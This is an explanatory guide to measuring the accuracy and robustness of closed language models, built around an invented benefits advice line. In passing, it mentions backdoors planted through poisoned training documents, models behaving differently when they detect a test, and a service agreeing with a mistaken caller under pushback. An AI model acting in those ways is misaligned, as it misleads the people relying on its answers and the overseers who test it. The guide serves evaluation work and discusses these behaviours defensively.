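# How to Judge and Earn Trust in a Language Model That Cannot Be Inspected

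## What users can and cannot know about a closed language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question or summarise a long document. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do many services that carry another organisation's name, from search engines to help desks. Most widely used models are closed, meaning that the company that trains the model (the provider) keeps it on its own computers and sells access to it. The organisation that builds a service on the model (the deployer) and the people who use that service see only the questions that go in and the answers that come out.

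Neither group can look inside the model to see why it gave a particular answer. Both have to judge from the outside how often its answers are right, decide how much to rely on them, and limit the damage from wrong ones.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Liao and Vaughan (2023) explain in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that a model's core operation is to predict the next token by computing a probability for each possible one, given the text so far. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred such steps. When the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers.

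The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the program turns input into output. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, the training data, gradually adjusting them to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. Further rounds of training favour the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. The weights are not organised like a database, so nobody can look up an entry for housing benefit and read what the model will tell a claimant.

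This is also why a fluent answer can be false. Suppose someone asks how much they may earn before they lose an allowance. A sentence with the wrong amount has the same grammar and assured tone as one with the right amount. If last year's amount occurs more often in the training data than this year's, the model may well be more likely to give the outdated one. Researchers call a plausible but false output a hallucination. Developers can make hallucinations rarer, for instance by having the model search a set of documents before it answers, but they cannot eliminate them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that no model can be factually correct on every possible input.

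A deployer usually reaches a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The deployer's software sends the question to the provider, along with the deployer's standing instructions, and the provider's computers send back the answer. The weights never leave the provider. Before a question reaches a model, the provider may, for example, filter it, add instructions, or route it to one of several models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found none whose API responses reveal which route a question took.

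### What each kind of access lets an outsider check

How much an outsider can establish about a model depends on what its provider shares. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares the checks available to users of closed models with those available to users of fully published ones. The table below adds the wide range of models in between.

| Access | What the outsider has | What the outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
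|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, through the product or the API | Share of right answers on chosen questions; stability when a question is repeated; whether published test scores can be reproduced; signs that a different model is answering | Why an answer came out; what the training data contained |
| Partial | Something more: token probabilities, downloadable weights without the training data, or confidential access for an auditor | Depends on the piece. With the weights, an outsider can run a fixed copy and examine its internal calculations | Usually the training data and how the developer used them |
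| Full | Weights, training data and training code | All of the above; whether test questions occur in the training data; errors in the code; parts of the training, by repeating them | Proof that these weights came from these data and this code; a guarantee about future answers |

Most deployers mainly need to know how often a model answers their own users' questions wrongly, and they can measure that with only API access and someone who knows the right answers. They cannot explain the errors from outside, or rule out a rare failure on a kind of question they never tried. Whether black-box tests can support a formal audit is disputed. Contracts can also hinder testing. In six of the nine cases that Abraham and Bucknall studied, the provider's terms either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in a way that may deter outside testers.

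### How much providers disclose

An outsider who cannot inspect a model can still read what its provider publishes. The most systematic measure of this disclosure is a yearly index of companies that build foundation models, which are large models that others build products on. The current edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator concerns one piece of information, such as the size of the training data or the existence of a change log. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4%, and the companies could then contest their scores.

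The mean score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to the index team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

The fall in the mean needs careful interpretation because both the indicators and the set of companies changed between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were made by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and 9 were unchanged. The team also deliberately made points harder to earn. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time with scores between 14 and 32, and without them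 the 2025 mean would be about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official page of the index.

The 17-point drop is therefore an imperfect measure of growing secrecy, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

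A few individual indicators are more useful than the total score for deciding whether to rely on a model. Twelve of the 13 companies publish results of capability tests, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, publish the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. None discloses how much the test questions overlap with the training data, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or prior exposure to the questions. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its model gives more accurate answers than the other companies' models.

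The 2025 edition was still the latest as of early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and researchers were still using its indicators to score models that autumn.

Even a well-documented test result may not describe the model that users get today. Seven of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish quantitative safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the API serves the model that was tested. A deployer should therefore use a provider's test scores to shortlist models, then run its own tests to judge their reliability.

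### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use the word "trust" for several things that don't always occur together. Trust is a user's expectation that the system's answers will be good enough to act on. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that expectation for a given task. Reliance is what the user does with the answer. A user may distrust an answer about a form but follow it anyway because the form is due and the office is closed. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Ryser and colleagues cite, treated trust as a way of deciding with incomplete information, which is what users of a closed model have to do.

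In the standard account, which John Lee and Katrina See wrote in 2004 about automation in general, trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much over-rely on it and accept wrong answers, while people who trust it too little under-rely on it and reject right ones.

If a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, a user who acts on every answer over-relies on it in ten cases, while a user who ignores every answer after one bad experience under-relies on it in ninety. Telling them that the model is right 90% of the time would show the second user how much help she is turning down, but it would not show either user which ten answers to check. Useful calibrated trust varies from question to question, so users need some signal of how reliable each answer is.

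Some evidence suggests that people already adjust their trust roughly. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Hallucinations left trust unchanged for 49%, lowered it slightly for 20% and lowered it a great deal for 31%. Some respondents said that their trust depended on the stakes; one trusted the information completely when an error would not matter and perhaps 70 to 80% when it had to be right. These self-reports from volunteers cannot show whether anyone's trust matched the accuracy of the answers. People seem less careful at work. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, 66% of employees relied on model output without checking its accuracy.

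### Confidence as the wrong target

*Unlearning Imperative*, a review by Kang, Bui and colleagues (November 2025), uses the section heading "trust under transparency constraints" for the problem of trusting what one cannot inspect. Most of the review concerns unlearning, the removal of particular data from a model after training, but its third research question is how to increase users' trust when a model's complexity or its owner's secrecy limits transparency.

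One proposal is that developers and deployers should audit the system for robustness, use attribution methods to trace outputs back to the inputs or evidence behind them, document the system in a standard form, and communicate uncertainty to users. They should also address risks specific to the field, with medicine as the main example.

The list is sensible, but the review collects other people's studies and does not test whether the layers work in combination. Some of them are also unavailable to a deployer who has only an API key. Integrated gradients, an attribution method the review recommends, and circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour to particular parts of the network, both require access to the model's internals.

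The more serious problem is the goal. Kang and colleagues describe practical approaches as aimed at "maintaining user confidence under constrained transparency", but it is easy to make users confident in a model that hasn't earned it. Experiments that Ryser and colleagues review found that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant, and that well-structured, fluent answers seem more trustworthy whether or not they are correct. A deployer who tried to maximise confidence could improve the layout, add citations that nobody checks, and report success while the error rate stayed the same or even rose.

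The review's own evidence better fits a goal other than maintaining confidence. It includes user studies in which phrases expressing doubt reduced over-reliance. Those phrases might count as a failure if the goal is to maintain confidence, but they are clearly an improvement for anyone who would otherwise have acted on a wrong answer.

The right aim is calibrated trust, which means that users should rely more on the system where measurement has shown it to be accurate and less where it has not. This aim already covers the concern that a good service does no good if nobody believes it, because those users are relying on it too little. Every method in the following sections is judged by this aim. A measure that makes users more confident counts as a harm unless it also makes the answers better or the good ones easier to pick out.

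### Whether open models remove the problem

One could argue that organisations should stop using closed models. If a model's weights, data and training code were public, outsiders could inspect them and would not need to judge the model from outside. Open-source software seems to show that public inspection works.

Many models called "open" are only partly so, because their developers release the weights but not the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the transparency index's indicators to 41 downloadable models. The 14 models with substantial access to data and code met 16.07 of the 24 on average, compared with 5.19 for the 27 that had open weights but limited access to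 data and code. Part of that gap is due to the grouping, since releasing data and code both places a model in the more open group and earns it points. But none of the 41, including the most open, met the indicator on overlap between training data and test questions. Newer releases scored lower than their predecessors in 11 of 24 comparisons and higher in only six, so a deployer cannot count on transparency improving with each release.

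Some language models are fully transparent, such as the OLMo series from the American institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus. Zingg and colleagues argue that even these leave users dependent on the developer's honesty, because they can't be verified the way software can. Anyone can compile published source code again and check, bit by bit, that the result matches the program they downloaded. The equivalent check for a language model would be to train it again, which few organisations could afford. Retraining would not settle the matter anyway, because current large-scale training is not deterministic and the same code and data yield different weights each time.

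Even users who could read a model's training data and weights would not fully know how it behaves. The training data are too vast to inspect in depth, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Users also cannot tell what the model does by reading its weights. Technical fixes are being developed but are not ready for the largest models. The most promising is attested training, in which secure hardware signs a record of the code it ran, the data it used and the weights it produced. So far researchers have shown it to be viable only for small models and for fine-tuning, and it requires users to trust the chip maker instead of the developer.

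This argument is about a dishonest developer, but most deployers have the more ordinary worry that an honest developer's model will sometimes be wrong about the rules. Openness has advantages here, as Zingg and colleagues also grant. A deployer who runs the model on its own machines knows that the model it tested is the one that answers, and nobody else can withdraw or alter it. If the training data is open, outsiders can search it for test questions and find out whether a good score means anything. Choosing an open model also means giving up little capability. On the independent ranking that Mozilla used, the top four models on 1 September 2026 were closed, but the best open one was only three points behind the leader.

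Public bodies have particular reason to care about how well a model is documented. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores the documentation of 39 models on criteria from the EU's AI Act. The mean score was 26.9 out of 42, and the larger version of Apertus scored highest, with 38.

Even with full access to a model's weights and training data, nobody can tell how often it will misstate a benefits rule. The deployer of an open model therefore still has to judge it mainly from outside, by asking it questions and counting the errors. Open models do make some later steps easier, especially keeping the system unchanged after testing.

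### An invented advice line

The numerical examples from here on use an invented service, a public agency's advice line on welfare benefits that receives 10,000 questions a month. People ask whether they qualify for a payment, how much they can earn before they lose it, which form to send and by what date. The agency uses a closed model, through a provider's API, to write the answers.

The agency, as the deployer, has only black-box access and public documents from the provider. Its own resources matter more: the text of the benefit rules, a record of the questions people ask, and caseworkers who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The callers have none of these. A caller wrongly told she does not qualify may never claim money she is owed, and one wrongly told he qualifies may later have to pay the money back.

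At this volume, each percentage point of error means 100 wrong answers a month, worded just as smoothly as the rest.

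## Setting an error target and measuring the error rate

The agency that runs the advice line wants to know whether it can trust the model. That question is too vague to test, because a test can only check a claim specific enough to turn out false. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, borrow a rule from the engineering of machines: a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from those conditions. For the advice line, the claim might look like this:

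| Part of the claim | The agency's choice |
|---|---|
| Questions | Everything callers ask about the agency's benefits, in the proportions in which they ask it |
| Users | Members of the public who cannot check the answer, writing in either of the service's two languages |
| Error | An answer that contradicts the rules in force that day, or omits a step without which the caller's claim would fail |
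| Severe error | An error that would cost a caller who acted on it at least a month's payment, because she never claims it or has to pay it back |
| Period and system | One calendar month, with the present model, instructions and rule documents |
| Target | At most 2% of the answers that reach callers are wrong, and fewer than 0.1% are severely wrong |

Referring a caller to a caseworker is not an error under this definition. Pan and colleagues also count a referral as reliable behaviour when the system cannot support an answer. The agency should still report coverage, the share of questions the system answers itself, next to the error rate, because a service that referred every question would have an error rate of zero.

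The claim also needs a count of all answers, right and wrong. Pan and colleagues mention the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The case shows that such an error can happen and reach a court, but not how often the chatbot was wrong, because it doesn't include the number of questions the chatbot answered. A file of complaints about the advice line would also lack that total.

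### What counts as an error, and for whom

A study of voting information shows how much the error rate depends on these definitions. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states in both English and Spanish, which gave 900 answers in each language. They graded 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, 16% incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate.

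Their summary says 12% of answers could seriously mislead a voter, counting only the outdated and inaccurate ones. But their grading scheme defines an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. A reader who cares about lost votes could reasonably count those answers too and take 29% as the error rate. The agency has to decide whether incomplete answers count as errors before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick the definition that gives the lower rate.

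The answers were also worse in Spanish. Only 55% were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. The gap was 7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and more than 20 for three of the other models. An agency that tested only in its main language would know little about how accurate the answers are for callers who use another.

### Why the average needs a second limit beside it

Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, one day late. An average counts these errors the same as two answers with an outdated office address, though a voter who believed the wrong date would have missed the election.

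Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point to NIST, the US standards agency. It objects that accuracy scores treat a result in the wrong format and a deleted database as equal failures. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools. When they examined full transcripts from a simulated customer-service desk, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final accuracy scores had not shown. The comment recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity along with the mean.

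The agency could instead weight each error by its severity and add up the results. The total is useful for comparing two models, but a fall in trivial errors can offset a rise in severe ones. A separate limit for severe errors prevents this.

### Why a system acting alone needs a stricter target

The Princeton University researchers judge that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone. Suppose caseworkers on the advice line check every draft and catch three out of four wrong ones. The model could then be wrong 8% of the time, and only 2% of the answers reaching callers would be wrong. If the answers go straight to callers, the model can be wrong only 2% of the time to meet the same target. The agency must also measure the caseworkers' catch rate, because people who see mostly good drafts may stop reading them closely.

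The agency should base the 2% target on a comparison with the service people get now. *Best Practice* (July 2026), a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends human baselines because a score alone does not show whether performance is strong or poor. The agency can have caseworkers answer the test questions without the model and grade their answers as it grades the model's. A 2% target would be an improvement if the caseworkers get 4% wrong, but if they get 1% wrong, the agency would need a good reason to accept the decline, such as much shorter waiting times.

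### Collecting the questions

The test questions should come from callers, because questions that staff make up tend to be cleaner and to follow the rulebook's headings. The agency can draw 500 at random from recent records, remove personal details, and leave the misspellings, missing facts and double questions as they are. Before launch, it can use old emails and telephone notes instead.

Drawing questions at random matters because the result should describe the whole month's questions. De la Fuente and colleagues had no log of voters' questions, so they consulted current and former election officials. They also picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and they warn that their results reflect these higher-risk conditions, not typical performance nationwide. The agency may well want a set of difficult questions too, such as questions about a rule that changed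 last month, but it should score them separately.

It should also keep the questions private. Public test sets, known as benchmarks, suffer from contamination, which means that a model trained on the questions or their format may score higher than it would on fresh ones. Outsiders cannot correct for this because none of the companies in the transparency index discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test sets. NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data their developers never see. According to Bordoloi (2026), it starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it cannot yet help anyone choose a model for benefits advice.

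With a closed model, the agency can keep the answer key to itself, but every test question passes through the provider's computers. The agency can check whether its contract lets the provider train on what it sends, and replace some of the questions for each new test.

Staff can also bias the test by adjusting the model's instructions until it does well on the 500 questions. The final score will then be too high for other questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final measurement, though it adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. An agency that wants 500 questions for the final test therefore has to collect several hundred more for tuning, and staff should not look at the 500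 until they have finished tuning.

### Answer keys and graders

Experts should write an answer key for each question before anyone sees the model's answers. De la Fuente and colleagues did this from official sources, listing the basic answer and the deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes a voter would need to know. For the advice line, one caseworker can write each key and another can check it against the rules. Each key needs a date, because a change in the rules can make a correct answer wrong.

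A few mistakes in the answer key can account for a large share of the recorded errors. If the key is wrong on 10 of 500 questions and the model answers those 10 correctly, the test records 10 false errors. If it records 40 errors in all, a quarter of them are false. The Princeton researchers found that faulty keys in their customer-service benchmark made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. When the researchers kept only the tasks with verified keys, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. It is therefore worth having a second expert check every answer marked wrong.

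Grading 500 long answers by hand takes days, so many testers have another language model do it. De la Fuente and colleagues used both. For the ordinary voter questions, a model first flagged possible omissions and errors, and then seven analysts graded the answers. Analysts later independently regraded a sample of 300 to check consistency. They also compared side by side the English and Spanish answers whose grades differed most, to see whether the answers differed or only the graders did.

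The International Network asks testers to check any model grader against human judgement on a representative sample. Overall agreement is a poor measure. If 8% of the answers are wrong, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 92% of the time and finds no errors. The agency should count how many of the answers its experts marked wrong were caught by the grader, and how many right answers the grader rejected. A random sample of 100 answers would contain only about eight wrong ones, so the agency needs a larger sample or extra wrong answers from the tuning stage.

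Human graders need checking as well. Two caseworkers can grade the same answers without seeing each other's marks, and a third can settle the disagreements. If the first two often disagree about what counts as severe, the definition is too vague and needs rewriting before the real test.

### Testing the product that people use

In November 2026 NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots with US voting questions. The results were disputed because part of the test used a developer interface instead of the apps and websites that voters use, where the provider may add its own instructions, filters and sources.

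The same problem affects the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, who reached five of their six models through an API and had to type the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. They acknowledge that an API may lack the consumer products' election safeguards and that Meta's results are not directly comparable with the others. Testers have known about this problem for some time. In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* acknowledges that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

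The difference can be large where it matters most. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes, in an update of 20 October, a new connection that brings registration rules, deadlines and voting locations into ChatGPT from Democracy Works, which compiles them with election officials. A test of the bare model, or of ChatGPT in June, would miss any improvement from this connection.

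API tests are still useful despite these disputes, because they measure what a developer gets by building on the model without adding anything. The advice line's callers use a different system, which combines the model with the agency's instructions, its search through the rule documents and its filters. A score from ChatGPT's website would therefore be as misleading for the agency as an API score is for a voter. The agency should submit test questions at the point where callers' questions arrive and grade what would appear on the caller's screen.

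Testing the parts separately is not enough either. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant whose search function finds an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, even though no part appears to have failed on its own. The advice line could give a caller last year's earnings limit in the same way.

The result applies only to the configuration tested, so the agency should record the model version, provider, settings and instructions along with every question and answer. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Pan and colleagues recommend that the deployer retest the affected parts when a prompt, model or tool changes. Test questions should look like ordinary ones, since a model may behave differently when the input contains signs of a test.

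### How much 500 answers can show

Suppose the agency runs its 500 questions through the finished service and 460 answers are right. That is 92% accuracy, or about 800 wrong answers a month if the service gets 10,000 questions. Another set of 500 questions would have given a somewhat different figure, so the agency needs a range.

A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval. For a share *p* of right answers among *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

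(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If the agency repeated the exercise many times with fresh random questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula becomes unreliable near 0 and 100%, where a good service's rate should be. With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 500, the Wilson interval runs from 89.3% to 94.1%, which means roughly 590 to 1,070 wrong answers a month.

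This result does not meet the agency's target, even with caseworkers approving every draft. They can bring the error rate down to 2% only if no more than 8% of the drafts are wrong, but the interval extends to 10.7%. The model could make at most 28 errors in 500 for the whole interval to fall below 8%. It could make at most three to show an error rate below 2% without caseworkers.

Quadrupling the number of questions to 2,000 would only halve the width of the interval. With the same 92% score, it would run from 90.7% to 93.1%. Scores for small groups are even less certain. If 50 of the 500 questions were in the service's second language and the model got 40 of them right, its score there would be 80%, with an interval from 67.0% to 88.8%. An agency that wants a more precise figure for those callers has to collect extra questions from them.

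The same calculation helps interpret other people's rankings. Each model in the voting study answered 150 ordinary questions in English. GPT-5.5 got 89% right and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 84%, a difference of eight answers. Their intervals, about 83 to 93% and 77 to 89%, overlap widely, so that difference alone is weak evidence for choosing one over the other. Muse Spark got 61%, and its interval of 53 to 69% puts it clearly behind both.

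Testing for severe errors takes much larger samples. Suppose the agency finds none among its 500 answers. If the true rate of severe errors is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 500 answers that is 0.6%, so the model could still be making 60 severe errors a month. To show a rate below 0.1%, the agency needs about 3,000 answers with no severe errors. If one turns up, it needs about 4,700 answers with no others.

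Even a good service can fail such a test. If its true severe error rate were 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, it would still have a 45% chance of making at least one severe error in 3,000 answers. An agency that cannot grade thousands of answers should say that it has not shown the rate to be below 0.1%, and rely on safeguards for the kinds of question where a severe error could occur.

Checks on graders have the same limit. In a second part of their study, de la Fuente and colleagues had a model grade all 600 answers to leading questions about disputed election claims. Analysts reviewed 5% of the grades, or 30 answers, and put the grader's accuracy between 92 and 100%. But even a perfect result on 30 answers is consistent with an error rate of 10%.

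### A fixed test and the questions it stands for

The interval from 89.3% to 94.1% estimates accuracy on all the questions that callers might have asked. The agency has already graded the answers to the 500 test questions, so it doesn't need an interval for those. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes the two measures that people confuse here. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. A deployer nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because future callers will ask different questions.

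The two measures call for different intervals. Suppose the agency asks each of *n* questions *k* times. Let *B* be the variation between questions, some being harder for the model than others, and *W* the average variation between repeated answers to the same question. The variance of the average score, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is then

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*).

Repeating the questions shrinks only the second term. For benchmark accuracy, the first term drops out because the questions are fixed. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, one run establishes its benchmark accuracy exactly, at 92%, but the interval for generalized accuracy remains as wide as before. Similarly, asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers but does not meet the 3,000-answer requirement for severe errors, because the 300 questions might not include the one kind that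 causes those errors.

Keller and colleagues demonstrated the difference on 22 leading models and three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who picked the higher scorer of such a pair would have little reason to expect better answers to new questions.

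The publication also tests a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging but required more assumptions. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a group of models averaged about 83%. Their results varied more from question to question on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables. They were less consistent across runs of the same question on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. A tester with the budget for more answers would therefore gain more from new questions on the penguin task and from repeated runs on the fallacy task. The agency has only one model and one run per question, so it cannot separate the two sources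 of variation and can keep using the Wilson interval.

The difficulty ratings that question writers gave the GPQA-Diamond items were only weakly related to how hard the items were for the models. Caseworkers may be equally poor at guessing which benefit questions a model will get wrong, which is another reason for the agency to draw its questions at random.

### Official guidance and its status

The final version of AI 800-3 came out in February 2026. Its companion on testing practice, AI 800-2, came out as a draft on 30 January 2026. The draft guides technical staff through defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its practices are voluntary, and it lists deployers among its main readers. Comments closed on 31 March, and the international guide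 still cited the draft in July.

The Princeton researchers welcomed the draft's structure but thought it focused too much on capability. They asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective and to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In their own tests, they ran each task five times. They also wanted reports to state whether a result is meant to support a system that assists people or one that acts alone.

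The International Network's guide builds on AI 800-2 and is written for outside testers. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The guide is most useful on elicitation (finding the prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do) and on validating model graders. It also calls for reporting uncertainty with every result. But it covers only ready-made automated tests and explicitly leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results, the two things the agency most needs help with.

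A third NIST document, AI 200-2, comes closer to meeting that need. It offers a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own goals, and is introduced in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Pan and colleagues summarise the stages as stating the objectives, constructing evaluations for the context, applying the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence. NIST published AI 200-2 as a draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October, so its details will probably change.

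## Testing whether answers hold up under repetition, rewording and pressure

The agency asked the advice line each of its 500 test questions once. Callers had written the questions in their own words, so the error rate already includes mistakes caused by odd wording. But it doesn't show which right answers were lucky. A caller who asks again the next day, or a neighbour who words the same question differently, may get a different answer. The test also left out events that rarely occur in a sample of first messages, such as a failed search of the rule documents or a caller who disputes the answer.

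A robustness audit tests for these problems. The tester takes questions with known answers, changes one condition at a time and counts how many right answers become wrong.

### Setting up the audit

The agency can use 100 randomly drawn questions whose answer keys two caseworkers have checked. It keeps the model, instructions, settings and rule documents the same, apart from the one thing it is testing.

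| Condition | What the tester does | What stays fixed | What the tester scores | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the identical question five times, in separate conversations | Everything | Share of right answers for each question | Four callers hear that they qualify and a fifth hears that she does not |
| Rewording | Writes five versions with the same meaning, or translates the question | The facts and the correct answer | Accuracy compared with the original wording | "How much can I earn?" gets the right limit and "What am I allowed to make?" gets a wrong one |
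| Format | Reorders the fields of a form or writes dates in another style | The content | Accuracy compared with the usual format | The service misses a deadline written as 2027-03-01 |
| Tool failure | Makes the document search time out or return an error | The question and the documents | Right answers and referrals, counted separately | The service gives an amount without having found the rule, and no warning |
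| Irrelevant documents | Adds repealed or unrelated rules to the collection | The document that holds the answer | Accuracy with and without the additions | The caller gets last year's earnings limit |
| Pushback | Replies that the answer is wrong, following a script | The first question and the script | Right answers abandoned and wrong ones corrected | The service agrees with a caller who is mistaken |
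| Hostile input | Tries to make the service break its rules | The rules and the version of the service | Number and severity of breaches | The service reveals another caller's details |

Five repeats, five rewordings and one run under each of the next four conditions give 1,400 answers. A model grader can sort them first if the agency has checked its judgments against those of its caseworkers. Hostile inputs need a different method because the tester invents them during testing.

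Testing repetition comes first because answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. If six answers in 100 differ between two identical runs and seven differ after rewording, the rewording probably had no effect.

The agency should also compare the answers to each question under both conditions, not just the two totals. Suppose adding irrelevant documents turns 12 answers from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. If the documents made no difference, each of those 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time. The split is therefore reasonable evidence that the documents made the answers worse, while a split of 9 to 6 would be almost no evidence of this.

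### What repeated runs can and cannot find

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure stability with a score they call outcome consistency. If a system succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on one task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and its overall score is the average across tasks. The score is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when exactly half succeed. Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so a single failure costs nearly two thirds of the score.

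A system that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the accuracy. With only five runs, an unstable system can also look more consistent than it is. If its true chance of success is 50%, its expected score over five runs is 0.2 instead of 0, because four or five of the runs often have the same result by chance.

A simpler measure is the chance of being right every time. A service with a 90% chance of being right on each run has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of being right five times in a row if the runs are independent. They often aren't, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two services are both 90% accurate. The first has a 90% chance on every question, so it would answer 59% of questions correctly five times in a row. The second always gets the same 90 questions in 100 right and the other ten wrong, so it would manage 90%.

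A caller who asks once has the same chance of a right answer from either service, but the agency would have to repair them differently. With the unsteady service, it could ask the model every question twice. One answer would be right and the other wrong 18% of the time, and both would be wrong only 1% of the time, so comparing them would expose most of the errors. This would find nothing with the steady service, so staff would have to identify the ten questions by checking answers against the rules, then correct the documents behind them or send those questions to caseworkers.

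Even the best models are somewhat unsteady on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 simple text and image questions, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but on average they got every variant right on every repeat in 85.8% of the families. The highest scorer was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

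Those figures overstate how often such models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the team only accepted a starting question if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a service that handles only text should do better. The results still show how misleading a single try can be. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of families solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share solved every time.

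For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. One of their five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

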